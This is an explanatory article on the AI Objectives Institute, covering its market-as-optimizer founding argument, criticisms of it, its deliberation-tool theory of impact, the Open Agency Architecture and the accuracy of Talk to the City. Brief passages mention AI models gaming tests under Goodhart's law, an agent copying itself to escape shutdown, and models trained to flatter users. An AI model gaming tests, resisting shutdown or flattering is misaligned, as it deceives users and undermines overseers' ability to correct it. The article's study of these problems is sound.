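# The AI Objectives Institute: theory of change, influence and criticisms

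## The founding idea: markets as optimizers with missing goals

The AI Objectives Institute (AOI) is a small American nonprofit research lab. It holds that both artificial intelligence systems and the institutions that build and govern them need fixing. Peter Eckersley, a computer scientist known for his work on internet security, co-founded it in 2021. On LessWrong, a forum where many people who worry about AI risk write, he listed his earlier jobs as chief computer scientist at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and director of research at the Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies and nonprofits.

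Eckersley died in September 2022. Deger Turan, an AI entrepreneur, then agreed to lead the institute, according to a summary of a Wired profile by the IAPP (2023), an association of privacy professionals. The profile said that AOI wanted to steer what AI pursues rather than hold it back. Colleen McKenzie has since been executive director.

AOI has stayed small. Every.org's donation page, *Ai Objectives Institute*, describes it as a small organization in Wilmington, Delaware, with nonprofit status dating to 2024. One of its larger known grants came earlier, and is listed in the Future of Life Institute's grant notice *AI Objectives Institute* (2023) as $500,000 for two software projects. One of these is Talk to the City, a tool for summarizing what large groups of people think. AOI's undated home page advertises jobs for economists, engineers and writers but gives no head count. *Aligning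 what?*, an entry in Shallow Review's survey of AI safety research, estimates that an entire line of research has five to ten full-time workers, and AOI is one of the groups and individuals it names there. That estimate gives a rough ceiling on AOI's staff for that part of its work.

### Objectives, alignment and Goodhart's law

An objective function is the quantity that designers build an optimizing system to increase or reduce. For a spam filter, it might be the share of messages it sorts correctly. Training adjusts the filter's internal numbers a little at a time to raise that share.

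Problems arise when the quantity being optimized is only a stand-in for what the designers care about. According to Goodhart's law, when a measure becomes a target, people or systems raise the measure without achieving what it stood for. A school under pressure to raise test scores can drill its pupils on the test. A coding model rewarded for each test its program passes can learn to write programs that recognize the tests and do nothing else useful.

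Technical alignment is research on making AI systems themselves pursue what their designers or users intend. This takes more than a better objective function. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) disputes the common assumption that training produces a model that satisfies the objective its designers gave it. It argues that three kinds of error guarantee a gap, however well the designers chose the objective: the model may be unable to represent the ideal solution (approximation error), the data are finite (estimation error), and training stops short of the best available settings (optimization error).

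People work on alignment partly because they worry about catastrophic risk, the risk that AI causes harm on the scale of mass death, permanent loss of human control or extinction. The last two are also called existential risks. The Global Priorities Institute's *Risks and Opportunities from Artificial Intelligence* compares the possible effects of AI with those of the Industrial Revolution and predicts that, if the comparison holds, both the dangers and the benefits will be dramatic.

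### Eckersley's argument

Eckersley applied these ideas from AI to the economy. He made the argument most concisely in two LessWrong comments addressed to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who had judged AOI's work harmful.

The argument begins with the claim that markets optimize. No central authority decides how much steel the world should make. Firms grow if they produce at low cost what buyers will pay for, and otherwise they shrink or close. Together, they behave somewhat like a very effective search for profitable arrangements.

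Eckersley wrote that some bad outcomes from markets "can be thought of as missing components of the objective function", the set of goals the market optimizes for. If nobody pays for a clean river, for example, a firm loses nothing by polluting it. Eckersley allowed that people disagree about which outcomes are bad.

The next step in the argument is that if companies build powerful AI systems to earn profit, those systems will pursue it harder and faster, and will leave out whatever the market leaves out. AOI's short public texts imply this more than they argue for it. AOI comes closest to arguing for it in a 2023 post, where it expects capable AI to enter decision-making systems that only human labor used to run. It follows from this step that someone must change the incentives around AI. On its home page, AOI accordingly talks about putting human objectives at the core of future economic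 systems as well as AI.

Others have made much the same comparison. The essay *The Capitalist Alignment Problem* treats AI alignment as a special case of a larger alignment problem in the structure of capitalism.

Eckersley supported adding missing incentives to markets, but he thought AOI's first public statements had leaned too heavily on missing goals. He wanted an "algorithmic approach" to whether and how to add the incentives, rather than to dismantle markets. That approach presumably means predicting how the market will respond to each reform and expecting surprises, as an engineer would when changing a training objective. He also wrote that taxes, subsidies and regulation, along with private measures such as product labels and companies' environmental and social targets, all have a significant chance of producing bad results through Goodhart's law and other processes. He considered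 these failures deeply analogous to failures of AI safety.

He also used the idea to explain part of the disagreement between the political left and right. He thought the two sides start with different estimates of whether markets fail to pursue the right outcome more often than bureaucracies intervene harmfully. He believed both happen, and gave AOI the task of making both rarer.

A hypothetical factory earns $10 on each unit it makes, and its smoke does $14 of harm to the neighbors. The owner pays none of the $14, so the factory runs, even though each unit leaves everyone taken together $4 worse off. The government then charges a tax of $14 a unit on the emissions its instruments measure. With its emissions fully measured, the factory would lose $4 a unit, so the owner would shut it down. But if the owner can hide the emissions for $3 a unit, the factory avoids the tax and keeps $7.

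| Case, per unit | Factory's profit | Harm to neighbors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | $10 | $14 | −$4 |
| Tax, honest reporting (factory stops) | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Tax, hidden emissions | $7 | $14 | −$7 |

The tax with concealment is worse than no tax, because the harm continues and the owner also spends $3 on hiding it. The government added the missing goal as a measurement, and the owner found it cheaper to change the measurement than to reduce the smoke. A larger tax would not help, since the owner is not paying it, but making concealment expensive would. If inspectors catch one hidden unit in ten, the penalty must exceed $70 a unit to make hiding unprofitable, because a tenth of the penalty must be more than the factory's $7.

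The same problem can arise if the owner uses an AI system that is perfectly aligned in the technical sense, meaning it does exactly what the owner intends. If the owner intends to make money, the system may look for a way to hide the smoke for $1 instead of $3, which would raise profit to $9 and leave the neighbors no better off. This is the strongest point in the founding argument, and it doesn't require the AI to malfunction. A market that tolerates smoke is flawed, but the claim that such flaws could lead to mass death or loss of human control needs further premises, which are not in the comments on LessWrong.

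### Does a market have an objective?

Wei Dai, a computer scientist and longtime contributor to LessWrong, replied to Eckersley that the framing made little sense. Dai wrote that a market, unlike an AI system, has no place in its code where designers set an objective. It is a group of people who each pursue their own interests and trade voluntarily. Dai attributed bad market outcomes to the way these people's choices interact, which can stop them from reaching Pareto efficiency, where nobody can gain without someone else losing. Dai also pointed to the large economic literature on market failure and government failure, and asked how AOI's approach compared with it.

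Suppose the factory's $14 of harm per unit falls on 1,400 neighbors, one cent each. If together they paid the owner $12 a unit to stop, the owner would be $2 better off, and so would the neighbors as a group. The bargain fails because each neighbor does better by letting the other 1,399 pay. On Dai's account, this explains the smoke, and calling it a missing term in an objective function redescribes the result without explaining how it came about.

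The two accounts also suggest different remedies. If a goal is missing, the natural step is to add it, for instance with a tax. If the neighbors cannot strike a bargain, one might help them organize or give them a right to sue. Dai referred Eckersley to the economists' theory of the second best, which holds that in an economy with several faults, correcting one can make matters worse. The last row of the table shows a small example, in which the government corrected the price of smoke but left inspections weak.

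Dai's comment only touches on a further difference, which is that a company stands outside the model it trains, while a legislature that taxes the factory is part of the society it governs. The factory's owner votes, lobbies and pays for campaigns, so even where a market has something like a dial for its objective, the people it governs can influence the setting. Another LessWrong commenter raised a related doubt about applying lessons from markets to AI. Researchers can inspect a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, or copy the model and test whether the copies use concepts consistently, but regulators can do neither with people. The commenter found it more plausible to use alignment research to improve capitalism.

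But Dai's contrast is too sharp on the AI side. If Maier and colleagues are right, designers can write down an objective and still not get a system that satisfies it. A model's code has a place for the objective, but what the trained model learns depends on the data and the training process. An AI developer is in a similar position to a tax authority, since each sets a target and then finds out what it has produced.

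The comparison also has a mathematical defense, though from outside AOI. The LessWrong post *Price recursion is the rational theory of reward* credits two researchers at AOI, Aanjaneya Kumar and Anders Sandberg, among others, with having noticed an intuitive likeness between markets and machine learning, and then tries to make it exact. It models an economy as a network in which factories pass goods to one another and finally to consumers, and adds up the consumers' satisfaction into one total. The price of a good at any point is the amount by which one more unit there would raise that total. Prices therefore work backward from the consumer. If a loaf is worth $3 to the person who eats it and a sack of flour makes two loaves, the sack is worth $6, and if a bushel of wheat makes half a sack, the bushel is worth $3. In symbols, for a simple chain with a single good at each stage,

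price at stage *k* = (extra output per extra unit of input at stage *k*) × (price at stage *k* + 1).

Backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, uses the same rule to work out how much each layer contributed to the final score. The post proves that when each firm in such a chain adjusts its methods to raise its own profit, the firms make the same changes that backpropagation would make to a network's weights.

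This result supports part of the analogy by showing how people who pursue only their own interests can, through prices, behave like a system that pursues a single total. But the model assumes that total. The author says only that one may imagine a global welfare objective, and concedes that the model does not settle where the consumers' utility functions come from. By default, the model also prevents anyone's satisfaction from depending explicitly on the flow of goods elsewhere in the network, so it has no obvious place for a neighbor who breathes the smoke from somebody else's trade. The mathematics therefore describes working markets rather than the failing ones that AOI's founding idea is about. Adding the neighbors' $14 to the total and saying that real prices leave it out would make "missing component" an accurate description, but it would not answer Dai's question about the cause.

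Eckersley did not answer the objection in either of his two comments, and AOI did not address it in its 2023 post. AOI expressed the hope there that solutions to problems in technical systems "may generalize to the dynamics of social systems, or vice versa", but did not defend the analogy. The post refers readers to the institute's February 2023 whitepaper, *A Research Agenda for the Production of a Flourishing Civilization*, for more detail, so any fuller answer would most likely be there. AOI also ran a project called Markets as Learning Optimizers, which compared optimization in AI and in social systems. This suggests that AOI thought the comparison still needed work.

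Dai's objection weakens AOI's metaphor more than its program. If the smoke persists because 1,400 people cannot reach an agreement that would benefit them all, it makes sense to build tools that help large groups find agreement. AOI moved in that direction. The P2P Foundation's wiki entry *AI Objectives Institute* reproduces what appears to be an earlier self-description, in which AOI called itself a lab "building AI tools for coordination and deliberation" and did not mention markets or objective functions.

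## How AOI argues that better institutions reduce AI risk

In a 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the AI Objectives Institute (AOI) set out its theory of impact, explaining how tools that help groups agree might make extinction less likely. It described failing to address existential risk as "a failure of social coordination" and expected better public deliberation and global coordination to reduce the risk. It also expected existing language models to improve deliberation, and socially useful AI work done now to influence how later AI develops.

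AOI also justified its work by arguing that solving technical alignment would not be enough to secure AI's benefits, and that mainstream AI research would neglect some ways of engineering AI that are easier to govern. But its case for deliberation software as a defense against existential risk depends on the claims about coordination, deliberation and timing.

### Would better deliberation reduce the risk?

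AOI calls reducing existential risk a universal public good, meaning that everyone benefits no matter who does the work. A lab that spends six months on safety tests protects its rivals' customers as well as its own, but gives those rivals six months to get ahead. Every lab might prefer that all of them slow down, but still refuse to slow down alone.

Poor coordination is the main obstacle only if labs and governments want roughly the same thing and can achieve it once they agree. Some developers, though, think the risk is small and have little reason to sign a burdensome agreement. It may also be that nobody knows how to keep a very capable system under control, and a promise to build only safe systems would not supply that knowledge. Coordination still matters because an agreement to wait would allow time for research, but someone has to do the research.

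AOI also argues that deliberation improves coordination. Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023) argue in *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* that the most powerful systems today are institutions such as governments, firms and NGOs, and that deliberation technology already helps align governance and diplomacy with what people want. McKenzie argues in *Scaling Deliberation @ Intelligent Cooperation Workshop* that discussion adds to voting because people change their minds, and because discussing their reasons may ease dilemmas that votes can produce.

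A standard example of such a dilemma has three voters choosing between a strict AI law, a mild one and none. The first ranks them strict, mild, none. The second ranks them mild, none, strict, and the third none, strict, mild. Two of the three prefer strict to mild, two prefer mild to none, and two prefer none to strict, so whichever option wins, a majority would rather have another. The third voter might object that a mild law would give false reassurance, and the others might show that it would not. If the third voter then moves mild above strict, a majority prefers the mild law to each alternative.

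Discussion helps here because one voter was mistaken about something. But two rival labs may understand each other perfectly and still keep racing because neither can check that the other has stopped. They need inspections and penalties more than better discussion, though public deliberation might help build support for a government that imposes such measures.

In *How Can AI Be Used to Inform Policymaking?*, Turan and McKenzie (2024) describe an encouraging case from Libya. In 2020 a United Nations adviser used Remesh, a tool that collects people's answers and has them vote on one another's, to find out what the public and leaders on both sides of the war needed. Turan and McKenzie credit the consultation with helping bring about a ceasefire within a week of deliberation. But the front line had already been stalled for months, so it is hard to tell how much the software contributed.

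AOI's case for using AI in deliberation starts from the limits of polls and focus groups. A poll can reach thousands of people but only with narrow questions, while a focus group lets people explain their views in full but is small. Turan and McKenzie argue that language models can process long answers from many people. *AI Mediation for Deliberation*, from the Knight First Amendment Institute, considers whether AI could ease a wider tension among broad participation, meaningful deliberation and political equality, in which gains in one tend to weaken the others.

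For AI to help, its summaries have to represent everyone faithfully, including people with offensive opinions. Turan and McKenzie warn that some safety training may make this harder, because a model trained on human ratings to be less offensive may soften what a participant said. They suggest linking every summary to the statements behind it and asking participants to confirm that it is accurate.

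Even a faithful summary has no effect if officials ignore it. Gordon (2026), who has helped local governments consult the public for nearly two decades, reports in *Governments Can Use AI to Repair Public Trust* that once officials have collected people's views, they are "not inclined to do anything with" them. Officials gain political power from holding a meeting but very little from analyzing what people said there, and some fear being held to what they hear. Cheaper analysis removes one excuse for ignoring the public, but it doesn't change those motives. *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* (Weinberg, 2026) also points to a lack of capacity, concluding that democratic institutions cannot yet govern AI-assisted deliberation in ways that serve democracy. This is a problem for AOI because the institutions that most need better deliberation may be the least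 able to run it.

AOI's claim about timing is the hardest to test. It described a "natural continuity" between useful AI work now and the long-term alignment of AI with human flourishing, but admitted that the relationship could be complex and unexpected. The claim is plausible if habits of consultation last. A ministry that learns to consult citizens about today's chatbots may do the same when it has to decide about far more capable systems. The claim fails if a few companies that never consult anyone make the decisive choices, or if the tools go out of date and leave no such habits behind. Turan and McKenzie's case studies used GPT-4 and GPT-4-Turbo, which newer models have long surpassed. Swapping in a better model is fairly easy, so the software may matter less in the long run than whether decision-makers get used to consulting people.

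### Choosing what to speed up

The 2023 post presents this as differential technological development, which means speeding up protective or beneficial technologies relative to dangerous ones. The order in which technologies arrive can matter even if they all arrive eventually. For example, if voice cloning becomes cheap before banks can detect cloned voices, fraudsters may have a year or two in which fraud is easier than it would have been had detection come first.

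AOI liked the approach because it does not require perfect predictions, can start at any stage of a technology's development, and lets people make progress without directly opposing existing incentives. Eckersley had set up the institute to change incentives, but AOI said the two strategies could complement each other.

AOI planned a paper that would model the choice of what to develop as a game with many rounds. In each round, civilization uses some of its capabilities, which either increases or reduces its autonomy and so affects how responsibly it can act in later rounds. AOI wanted to find properties of the world worth protecting throughout the game. One candidate was justified confidence that machine-generated statements are usually true, because people who lose that confidence have a harder time judging everything else.

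It divided its research into three avenues:

- **Sociotechnical alignment** meant designing AI systems and institutions that people can govern.
- **Scalable coordination** meant helping larger groups cooperate and deliberate, and included Talk to the City.
- **Human autonomy** meant keeping people able to notice threats and act in their own interests. Tools that identify machine-made content are the sort of thing AOI had in mind.

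AOI planned no technical alignment research or interpretability research (the study of what happens inside a model), except on how to fit technical systems into social ones. It also ruled out research on making models more powerful. It called progress in alignment and interpretability essential, but thought somebody also had to prepare governance to use the results. This is a reasonable division of labor for a small lab, but it means AOI's plan works only if others solve the technical problems.

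### The virtuous circle

Turan and McKenzie also argue that the process could reinforce itself in a "virtuous circle". In their account, better language models improve the tools that summarize public opinion. Those tools help people act together, including on AI governance and safety, and better governance improves AI's effect on society.

One difficulty is that AI may speed up developers more than it speeds up institutions. Suppose a ministry takes 60 weeks to write a rule on AI and spends 8 of them reading public comments. Software that reads the comments in an afternoon would shorten the process by about 13%. If developers use the same AI models to halve the time between releases, the ministry ends up further behind than before. But Turan and McKenzie also hope that wider and more transparent consultation will slow the loss of trust in democracy, and a rule that people accept may be worth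 a delay.

In a transcribed conversation, McKenzie said that AOI had not yet given Talk to the City a "recursive loop", which would help an ongoing conversation evolve and document it along the way. Without the loop, staff can still run a new consultation after each decision, but they have to organize it themselves.

More capable models also change deliberation itself, because AI agents can deliberate on their users' behalf. In *Habermolt*, Low, Duys and colleagues expect such agents to allow participation on an unprecedented scale, but also to bring alignment problems that researchers understand poorly. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* criticizes an older idea, the digital twin that predicts a person's views, because people can't correct a twin that predicts their views incorrectly. The same criticism applies to AOI's 2023 design for Talk to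 the City, which gave each cluster of opinion its own chatbot. If the agents in a deliberation are misaligned, better AI may not improve governance.

### Six problems with one name

By February 2024 AOI had doubts about the word "alignment". In *The Problem With the Word ‘Alignment’*, Grietzer and Jha (2024) argue on AOI's behalf that people use the word for at least six different problems.

| | Problem | Example of success |
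|---|---|---|
| P1 | Avoiding takeover by AI agents that develop goals of their own | An agent does not copy itself to escape being switched off |
| P2 | Making AI's reasoning intelligible | A bank can find out why its model refused a loan |
| P3 | Making AI good at the task as specified | A coding model writes the program the user asked for |
| P4 | Enhancing human agency rather than eroding it | A pupil with an AI tutor still learns to write |
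| P5 | Having AI agents learn a human utility function, a complete ranking of outcomes by how much people value them | A household robot works out what the family cares about |
| P6 | Getting good systemic and long-term outcomes | Landlords' pricing systems do not push up a whole city's rents |

Because of this confusion, many mainstream researchers count steady progress on P3 as alignment work, while people worried about takeover dismiss it as ordinary product development labelled as safety. Grietzer and Jha want both sides to say how they think progress on P3 bears on P1.

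Some readers on LessWrong were happy to use a broad word. One compared it to "ethics", which covers several fields but still tells you something about a person's work. Another would have merged P4 into P6. particlemania, a user who defended the essay, replied that the six were only "very rough attempts at demarcating research tastes". To show how P1 and P4 differ, particlemania gave the example of an AI that keeps people safe and happy but leaves them no say in anything.

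Grietzer and Jha mainly criticize what they call the Berkeley Model, which they trace to the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, in the late 2010s. In this model, an advanced AI agent either has a human utility function or is motivated to take over, so solving P5 is effectively both necessary to prevent takeover and enough to secure a good future. They object to three of the model's assumptions.

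They call the first "content indifference", the idea that engineers can work out how to give an AI any goal and leave society to choose the goal. But some goals may be much easier to reach with one training method than with another. For example, a company might train its model on ratings that users give right after each answer. This method suits a goal like "please the user" but not "leave the user more capable in five years", because no rating given on the spot can measure that. If the public later chose the second goal, the company might have to start again with a different method.

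Grietzer and Jha also doubt that learning human values is the central difficulty, an assumption they call the value-learning bottleneck. People treat their friends with care without knowing everything their friends want, so complete knowledge of someone's values may not be necessary. It is also not sufficient, since a con artist can understand a victim's values well. They add that many influential AI products will combine a model with instructions, plug-ins, an interface and users' habits, and that the behavior that matters comes from the combination.

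Their third objection is to context independence, which means thinking about AI's goals apart from the economy that produces it. They return to Eckersley's worry that markets favor powerful profit-seeking systems, and add pressures from bureaucracy, politics, ideology and reputation. Flattery is a recent example. According to Schneier on Security's *Separating AI’s Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* (2026), developers choose to train models that please users with flattery and an appearance of competence. The article classes this as a technological problem, but a company that depends on returning users has an obvious reason to train models this way.

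One LessWrong commenter suspected that the Berkeley Model was a straw man of what people at Berkeley believed, but the discussion went no further after someone asked what the misunderstanding was. The suspicion has some basis. Stuart Russell, who founded CHAI, proposed in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* that machines should remain uncertain about what people want, so that they have reason to ask and to accept being switched off. Such a machine can be safe before it has learned a full utility function. Russell also discussed misuse and people's growing dependence on machines, which a good utility function would not automatically fix.

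Grietzer and Jha are more persuasive as critics of how people talk about AI than as critics of a school of thought. They concede that the model's assumptions no longer dominate technical research, and say it persists mostly in broad discussions of strategy. Anyone who goes straight from "once we solve alignment" to utopia is using something like it. Their objections apply to that way of talking even if CHAI's researchers never held the model in so simple a form.

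The essay also departs from AOI's founding picture. Grietzer and Jha considered adding an "institutional alignment problem" to the technical one but decided against it because they were wary of implying that designing good institutions means getting people to carry out "some preconceived utility function". Their concern is close to Wei Dai's complaint about markets. They preferred the capabilities approach of the philosopher Martha Nussbaum and the economist Amartya Sen, which judges a society by what its members are actually able to do and be, such as staying healthy or taking part in politics. They promised to explain how it applies to AI in their next post, but it is unclear whether that post ever appeared. If it did not, one reason may be that both had moved from staff positions at AOI to affiliate roles.

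### From incentives to software, and back

Under Eckersley, AOI initially focused on market incentives. By 2023 it called itself a research incubator and hosted a wide range of projects, including wargames about advanced AI and an early-warning system for supply chains. It said that combining theory with practice let it support different approaches and learn from each. Deger Turan had taken over after Eckersley died, and the change of leader probably contributed to the broader focus, though AOI did not say so.

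The most ambitious project was the Open Agency Architecture (OAA), which started with davidad's December 2022 proposal, *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. An OAA system divides a problem among people and AI systems with limited tasks instead of trusting one all-purpose AI, and people oversee the points where the parts connect. Ségerie and Kolly explain in *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* that it is called an "agency" because it works more like an international organization than a single agent.

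In May 2023 Turan, Collins and colleagues, in *Roadmap for a collaborative prototype of an Open Agency Architecture*, planned a small version for decisions such as how to spend a city's budget. Experts or policymakers would list the options, and a language model would turn the list into a formal description. Experts would predict what each option would lead to. Residents would name what they cared about, such as fairness, and say how much weight each thing deserved. The software would then look for a compromise by Nash bargaining, which for two groups means choosing the option *x* that maximizes

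(*u*₁(*x*) − *d*₁) × (*u*₂(*x*) − *d*₂),

where *u* is a group's score for the option and *d* is the score it expects if the talks fail, with neither group ending up below its *d*. In the code that davidad had written, failed talks meant that one group, picked at random, decided alone. Say the first group scores a park 10 and a library 0, the second group scores them the other way round, and both score a sports hall 7. If talks fail, each group has an even chance of 10 or 0, so *d* is 5 for both. The hall gives (7 − 5) × (7 − 5) = 4. The park and the library each leave one group below 5, so the software picks the hall.

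Turan and colleagues valued OAA because it connected alignment with old problems of governance. Their other reason was tactical, since OAA's formal checks might slow AI development and labs would be more likely to accept the delay if they had seen a working example.

It is unclear whether AOI ever finished the prototype. In March 2024 davidad wrote that Safeguarded AI, a program at the British research funder ARIA, had made the original draft largely outdated, and he stopped using the name "OAA". *Open Agency Architecture*, a LessWrong reference page by Lakin, Leventov and niplav last updated that April, names another organization, Atlas Computing, as OAA's intended home.

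Meanwhile, Talk to the City had found users. In the PL Network directory, AOI says it built the tool to test whether AI can help people have productive conversations in larger numbers, faster and more inclusively, and that it favors work that for-profit companies are unlikely to do. The most likely reasons the tool came to overshadow AOI's other projects are more practical: it worked well enough to use, had a partner in Taiwan's government, and shared in the Future of Life Institute's grant.

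AOI has since put incentives first again. Its home page describes a lab "decoding and realigning the incentives that determine AI futures". The page mentions AOI's charitable status, so it probably dates from 2024 or later, after the OAA roadmap. In the roadmap, "broad public input and scalable cooperation" would put human objectives at the core of AI and the economy, and the home page adds "free markets" to that list. AOI gives no reason on the page for the change of emphasis. It may have decided that better deliberation achieves little while the incentives around AI stay the same. This is a guess, though it would fit Gordon's experience with local governments.

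## Talk to the City: how it works, how accurate it is and what it has changed

Talk to the City is software for groups that collect more written or spoken answers than their staff can read. A language model sorts the answers into topics and claims, and links each claim to the words that support it. Anders Sandberg recalled that the idea came from Eckersley, when the two discussed how AI might draw out the preferences of large populations. *Talk to the City*, a set of machine-translated notes from Japan by nishio, quotes his recollection.

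### From one answer to a report

The AI Objectives Institute's *Process Card*, a May 2024 description of the tool, gives the example of a labor union asking its members what its top priorities for improving workplace conditions should be. The question is deliberately open because AOI meant the tool for groups whose leaders are unsure which issues matter most and don't want to prejudge them by asking narrow questions.

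Suppose a hospital porter answers, "Nights are two people short, so nobody gets a proper break. I'd take more staff over a raise. And we only see the schedule three days ahead." The union puts this in a spreadsheet with everyone else's answers and uploads it. The union can first edit the instructions to the model, for example to change the number of topics or the length of the quotations. If the porter had left a voice message, speech recognition software would have turned it into text.

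In the version that Turan and McKenzie used, the model first reads all the answers and drafts a list of topics and subtopics. "Staffing" might contain "Night shifts" and "Breaks", and "Scheduling" might contain "Notice". The model then writes out the claims in each answer and files each one under a subtopic. The porter's answer might produce "Night shifts need more staff" and "Schedules should come out earlier", both linked to the porter's own words. Finally, the model merges claims that mean the same thing. If 30 members want more night staff, the report has one claim linked to 30 quotations.

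The result is a web page that lists the most common topics first. A union officer can open "Staffing", then "Night shifts", and read what the porter wrote. Under AOI's process, the union then publishes the report so members can compare their views with other people's. AOI said the model's work usually cost less than $10 for about 100 paragraph-long answers.

The porter's second sentence is harder to classify because it ranks staffing above pay. The model could put it under either topic or merge it with the general demand for staff. A negotiator reading the report would then learn that members want more staff and more money, but not that some would give up one to get the other. Putting common topics first can also mislead, since pay will rank above night shifts if 80 members mention pay in passing and 30 are ready to quit over night shifts.

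AOI's process also analyzes disagreement. *Finding cruxes in T3C*, a developer's account of a prototype, describes one method. For each subtopic, the model writes a "crux", a statement meant to split the speakers as evenly as possible, and predicts who would agree with it. One crux for the union might be "We should accept a smaller raise in return for more night staff." The model would predict that the porter agrees, though the porter has never seen the statement.

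The prototype then compares the cruxes in pairs to find the most controversial ones. A speaker adds 0 to a pair's score by agreeing with both statements or disagreeing with both, 1 by agreeing with only one, and 0.5 if either opinion is unknown. A pair can therefore get the maximum score even when all the speakers hold the same opinions. For example, if all 100 members agree that nights are short of staff and disagree that breaks are long enough, the pair scores 100. Rewording the second statement as "breaks are too short" would reduce the score to 0. Asking the model for statements that split the group makes such cases rarer, but the score still depends on how the model phrases each statement.

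The developer tried the prototype on essays about AI and found a different mistake. It attributed to the writer Katja Grace the view that work on AI capabilities is crucial for alignment, which her essay lists among other people's opinions in order to address it. The developer caught the mistake by tracing the claim back to its source, which is a good argument for attaching quotations to claims. But the quotation alone may not be enough, because the words were in her essay.

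### How the tool has changed

In 2023 the tool instead extracted the arguments first and turned each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that places statements with similar meanings close together. Clustering algorithms then grouped nearby arguments, and a language model named the groups. The report was a map with a dot for each argument. *Recursive Public* (Devine, Krasodomski-Jones and colleagues, 2023) contrasts this way of grouping ideas by their content with Polis, a survey tool that groups people by how they vote on one another's statements.

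The first open-source release had only one level of clusters. In *Conversation with AI Objectives Institute*, a transcript from Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs that apparently dates from late 2023, Turan explained that small datasets did not need two levels. Turan also showed the ministry the chatbots that spoke for each cluster, and said that the chatbots would probably not represent the community accurately. People who tried them often did not know what to ask.

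By mid-2024 the model drafted the two levels of topics before extracting any claims, and the reports no longer depended on a map of dots. These changes probably made the reports easier to read, but they gave the first draft of the topic list a lot of influence, since a claim that fit none of the topics had no obvious place. Turan and McKenzie found that they often had to run the tool, look at the topics and then tell the model which ones to merge or rename. The crux analysis was an optional stage added to this version.

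### How accurate are the reports?

AOI's most detailed test used interviews from Michigan. In the summer of 2023, it worked with Silent Cry, a nonprofit that serves formerly incarcerated people and their families, to record about eight hours of video with 12 people, 10 of whom had been in prison. The tool extracted 529 claims. Each participant checked the claims from their own interview and flagged any they objected to.

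| Reason for flag | Claims | Share of 529 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate summary | 7 | 1.32% | Corrected |
| Wrong topic | 4 | 0.76% | Corrected |
| Duplicate or other request to remove | 15 | 2.84% | Removed |
| Total | 26 | 4.91% | |

AOI reports 4.91% as the error rate, but only the 11 claims in the first two rows, about 2%, were clearly wrong, because participants could ask AOI to remove a claim for other reasons. Turan and McKenzie also found no invented claims. These are good results for a 2023 project, and it is a strength that the speakers checked their own claims. But the sample is small and the errors were uneven. Six participants flagged nothing, while one flagged more than 13% of their claims.

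More seriously, the test counted errors in what the tool extracted but not opinions it missed. One woman left prison, could not find housing and moved into an abandoned house because she felt safest there. She repaired it over the years, and eventually the owner signed it over to her. Every version of the report left this story out of the quotations about access to housing. The omission did not affect the error rate, because there was no claim for her to flag. AOI could have measured omissions by having people list the points in a sample of interviews by hand and counting how many reached the report.

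With large datasets, the model also conflated separate questions. In a report on Taiwanese workshops about AI, it combined the question of whether smart wheelchairs would reduce patients' trips to the hospital with the question of whether technology would reduce the number of people who accompany them. Turan and McKenzie advise users to look for this sort of conflation more than for invented statements. Tone is also a difficulty because transcripts lose the nonverbal cues that mark sarcasm, as Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, pointed out to Turan.

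In its reports up to May 2024, the AI Objectives Institute found that up to 10% of extracted opinions repeated others in the same topic or were in the wrong one. It asked readers to treat the reports as "accurate but not precise". It also assumed that whoever runs a survey can reach a representative sample, which the software can't ensure. If day workers have more time to answer the union's survey, the porter's complaint will look rarer than it is. When the Mina Foundation, which governs a blockchain project, tried the tool, fewer than half of its members responded and many voted without giving reasons, so the report was thin. Another limit AOI lists is that the process has no repeated rounds, so the porter can't reconsider after reading what the day shift said.

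Nobody seems to have independently evaluated Talk to the City. In 2024 AOI said it was comparing the tool with older methods of sorting text, but it does not appear to have published the results. A current model would probably make fewer mistakes than GPT-4 did on the Michigan interviews, though nobody seems to have published a test of that.

Studies of other tools give only indirect evidence about Talk to the City. Sharoff (2026), in *The Almost Intelligent Revolution*, reviews an experiment with 5,734 British residents on Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, which drafts statements that a divided group might accept. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators, but support grew more for majority positions than for minority ones. Talk to the City does not draft compromises, so it may not have this effect, although a report that puts the most common topics first could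 also push readers toward majority positions. Sharoff also describes a study of 1,850 Germans who were less willing to take part in deliberation if AI facilitated it. Accurate reports would not solve that problem, but letting people check the sources, as Talk to the City does, might help. *Public Perceptions of Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) presents a tool with the same design, VoicesView, which summarizes comments from city council meetings and links them to the original text and video.

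### What has it changed?

AOI's hope of a virtuous circle depends on these reports improving how people govern AI. A report can be useful without doing that, so it helps to separate the steps:

1. Someone used the tool.
2. Officials, or others with the power to decide, read the report.
3. They changed a decision because of it.
4. The decision concerned AI.
5. AI risk fell as a result.

| Case | Highest step with evidence |
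|---|---|
| Taiwan's AI assemblies | 2 |
| Recursive Public | 2 |
| Michigan interviews | 1, possibly 2 |
| Japanese election program | 1, possibly 2 |
| Japanese comments on AI and copyright | 1 |
| Mina Foundation | 1 |

Taiwan showed the most official interest. In 2023 the Taiwan AI Academy ran five workshops, called the AI assemblies, on subjects such as medical data and education. More than 400 participants gave over 2,000 opinions, which the organizers summarized by hand, with Polis and with Talk to the City. The Talk to the City report identified themes common to several workshops, such as the effects of AI on society and culture. Turan and McKenzie thought a human analyst might have kept to the official subjects, but they had no human report to compare it with. People from the digital ministry and AOI then interviewed users, who said the report explained the context of the issues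 better than earlier tools did. The case reaches step 2 because the ministry was clearly familiar with the report. Turan and McKenzie do not name a policy that changed.

Taiwan also came close to step 4. Tang told Turan that the ministry was using transcripts from two public workshops, in Taipei and Tainan, to align TAIDE, Taiwan's own language model. If so, public deliberation influenced an AI system. But Tang said the work relied on a lot of careful human reading and summarizing, and that there had been no way to import the workshop videos into Talk to the City. So the credit seems to belong to the workshops and the people who read the transcripts.

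Tang also wanted to try the tool inside the ministry, so that officials would understand its limits before they offered it to the public. Tang said that without a way to find or resolve cruxes, the tool was "just a glorified focus group". Turan agreed to the trial, but there seems to be no public account of how it went.

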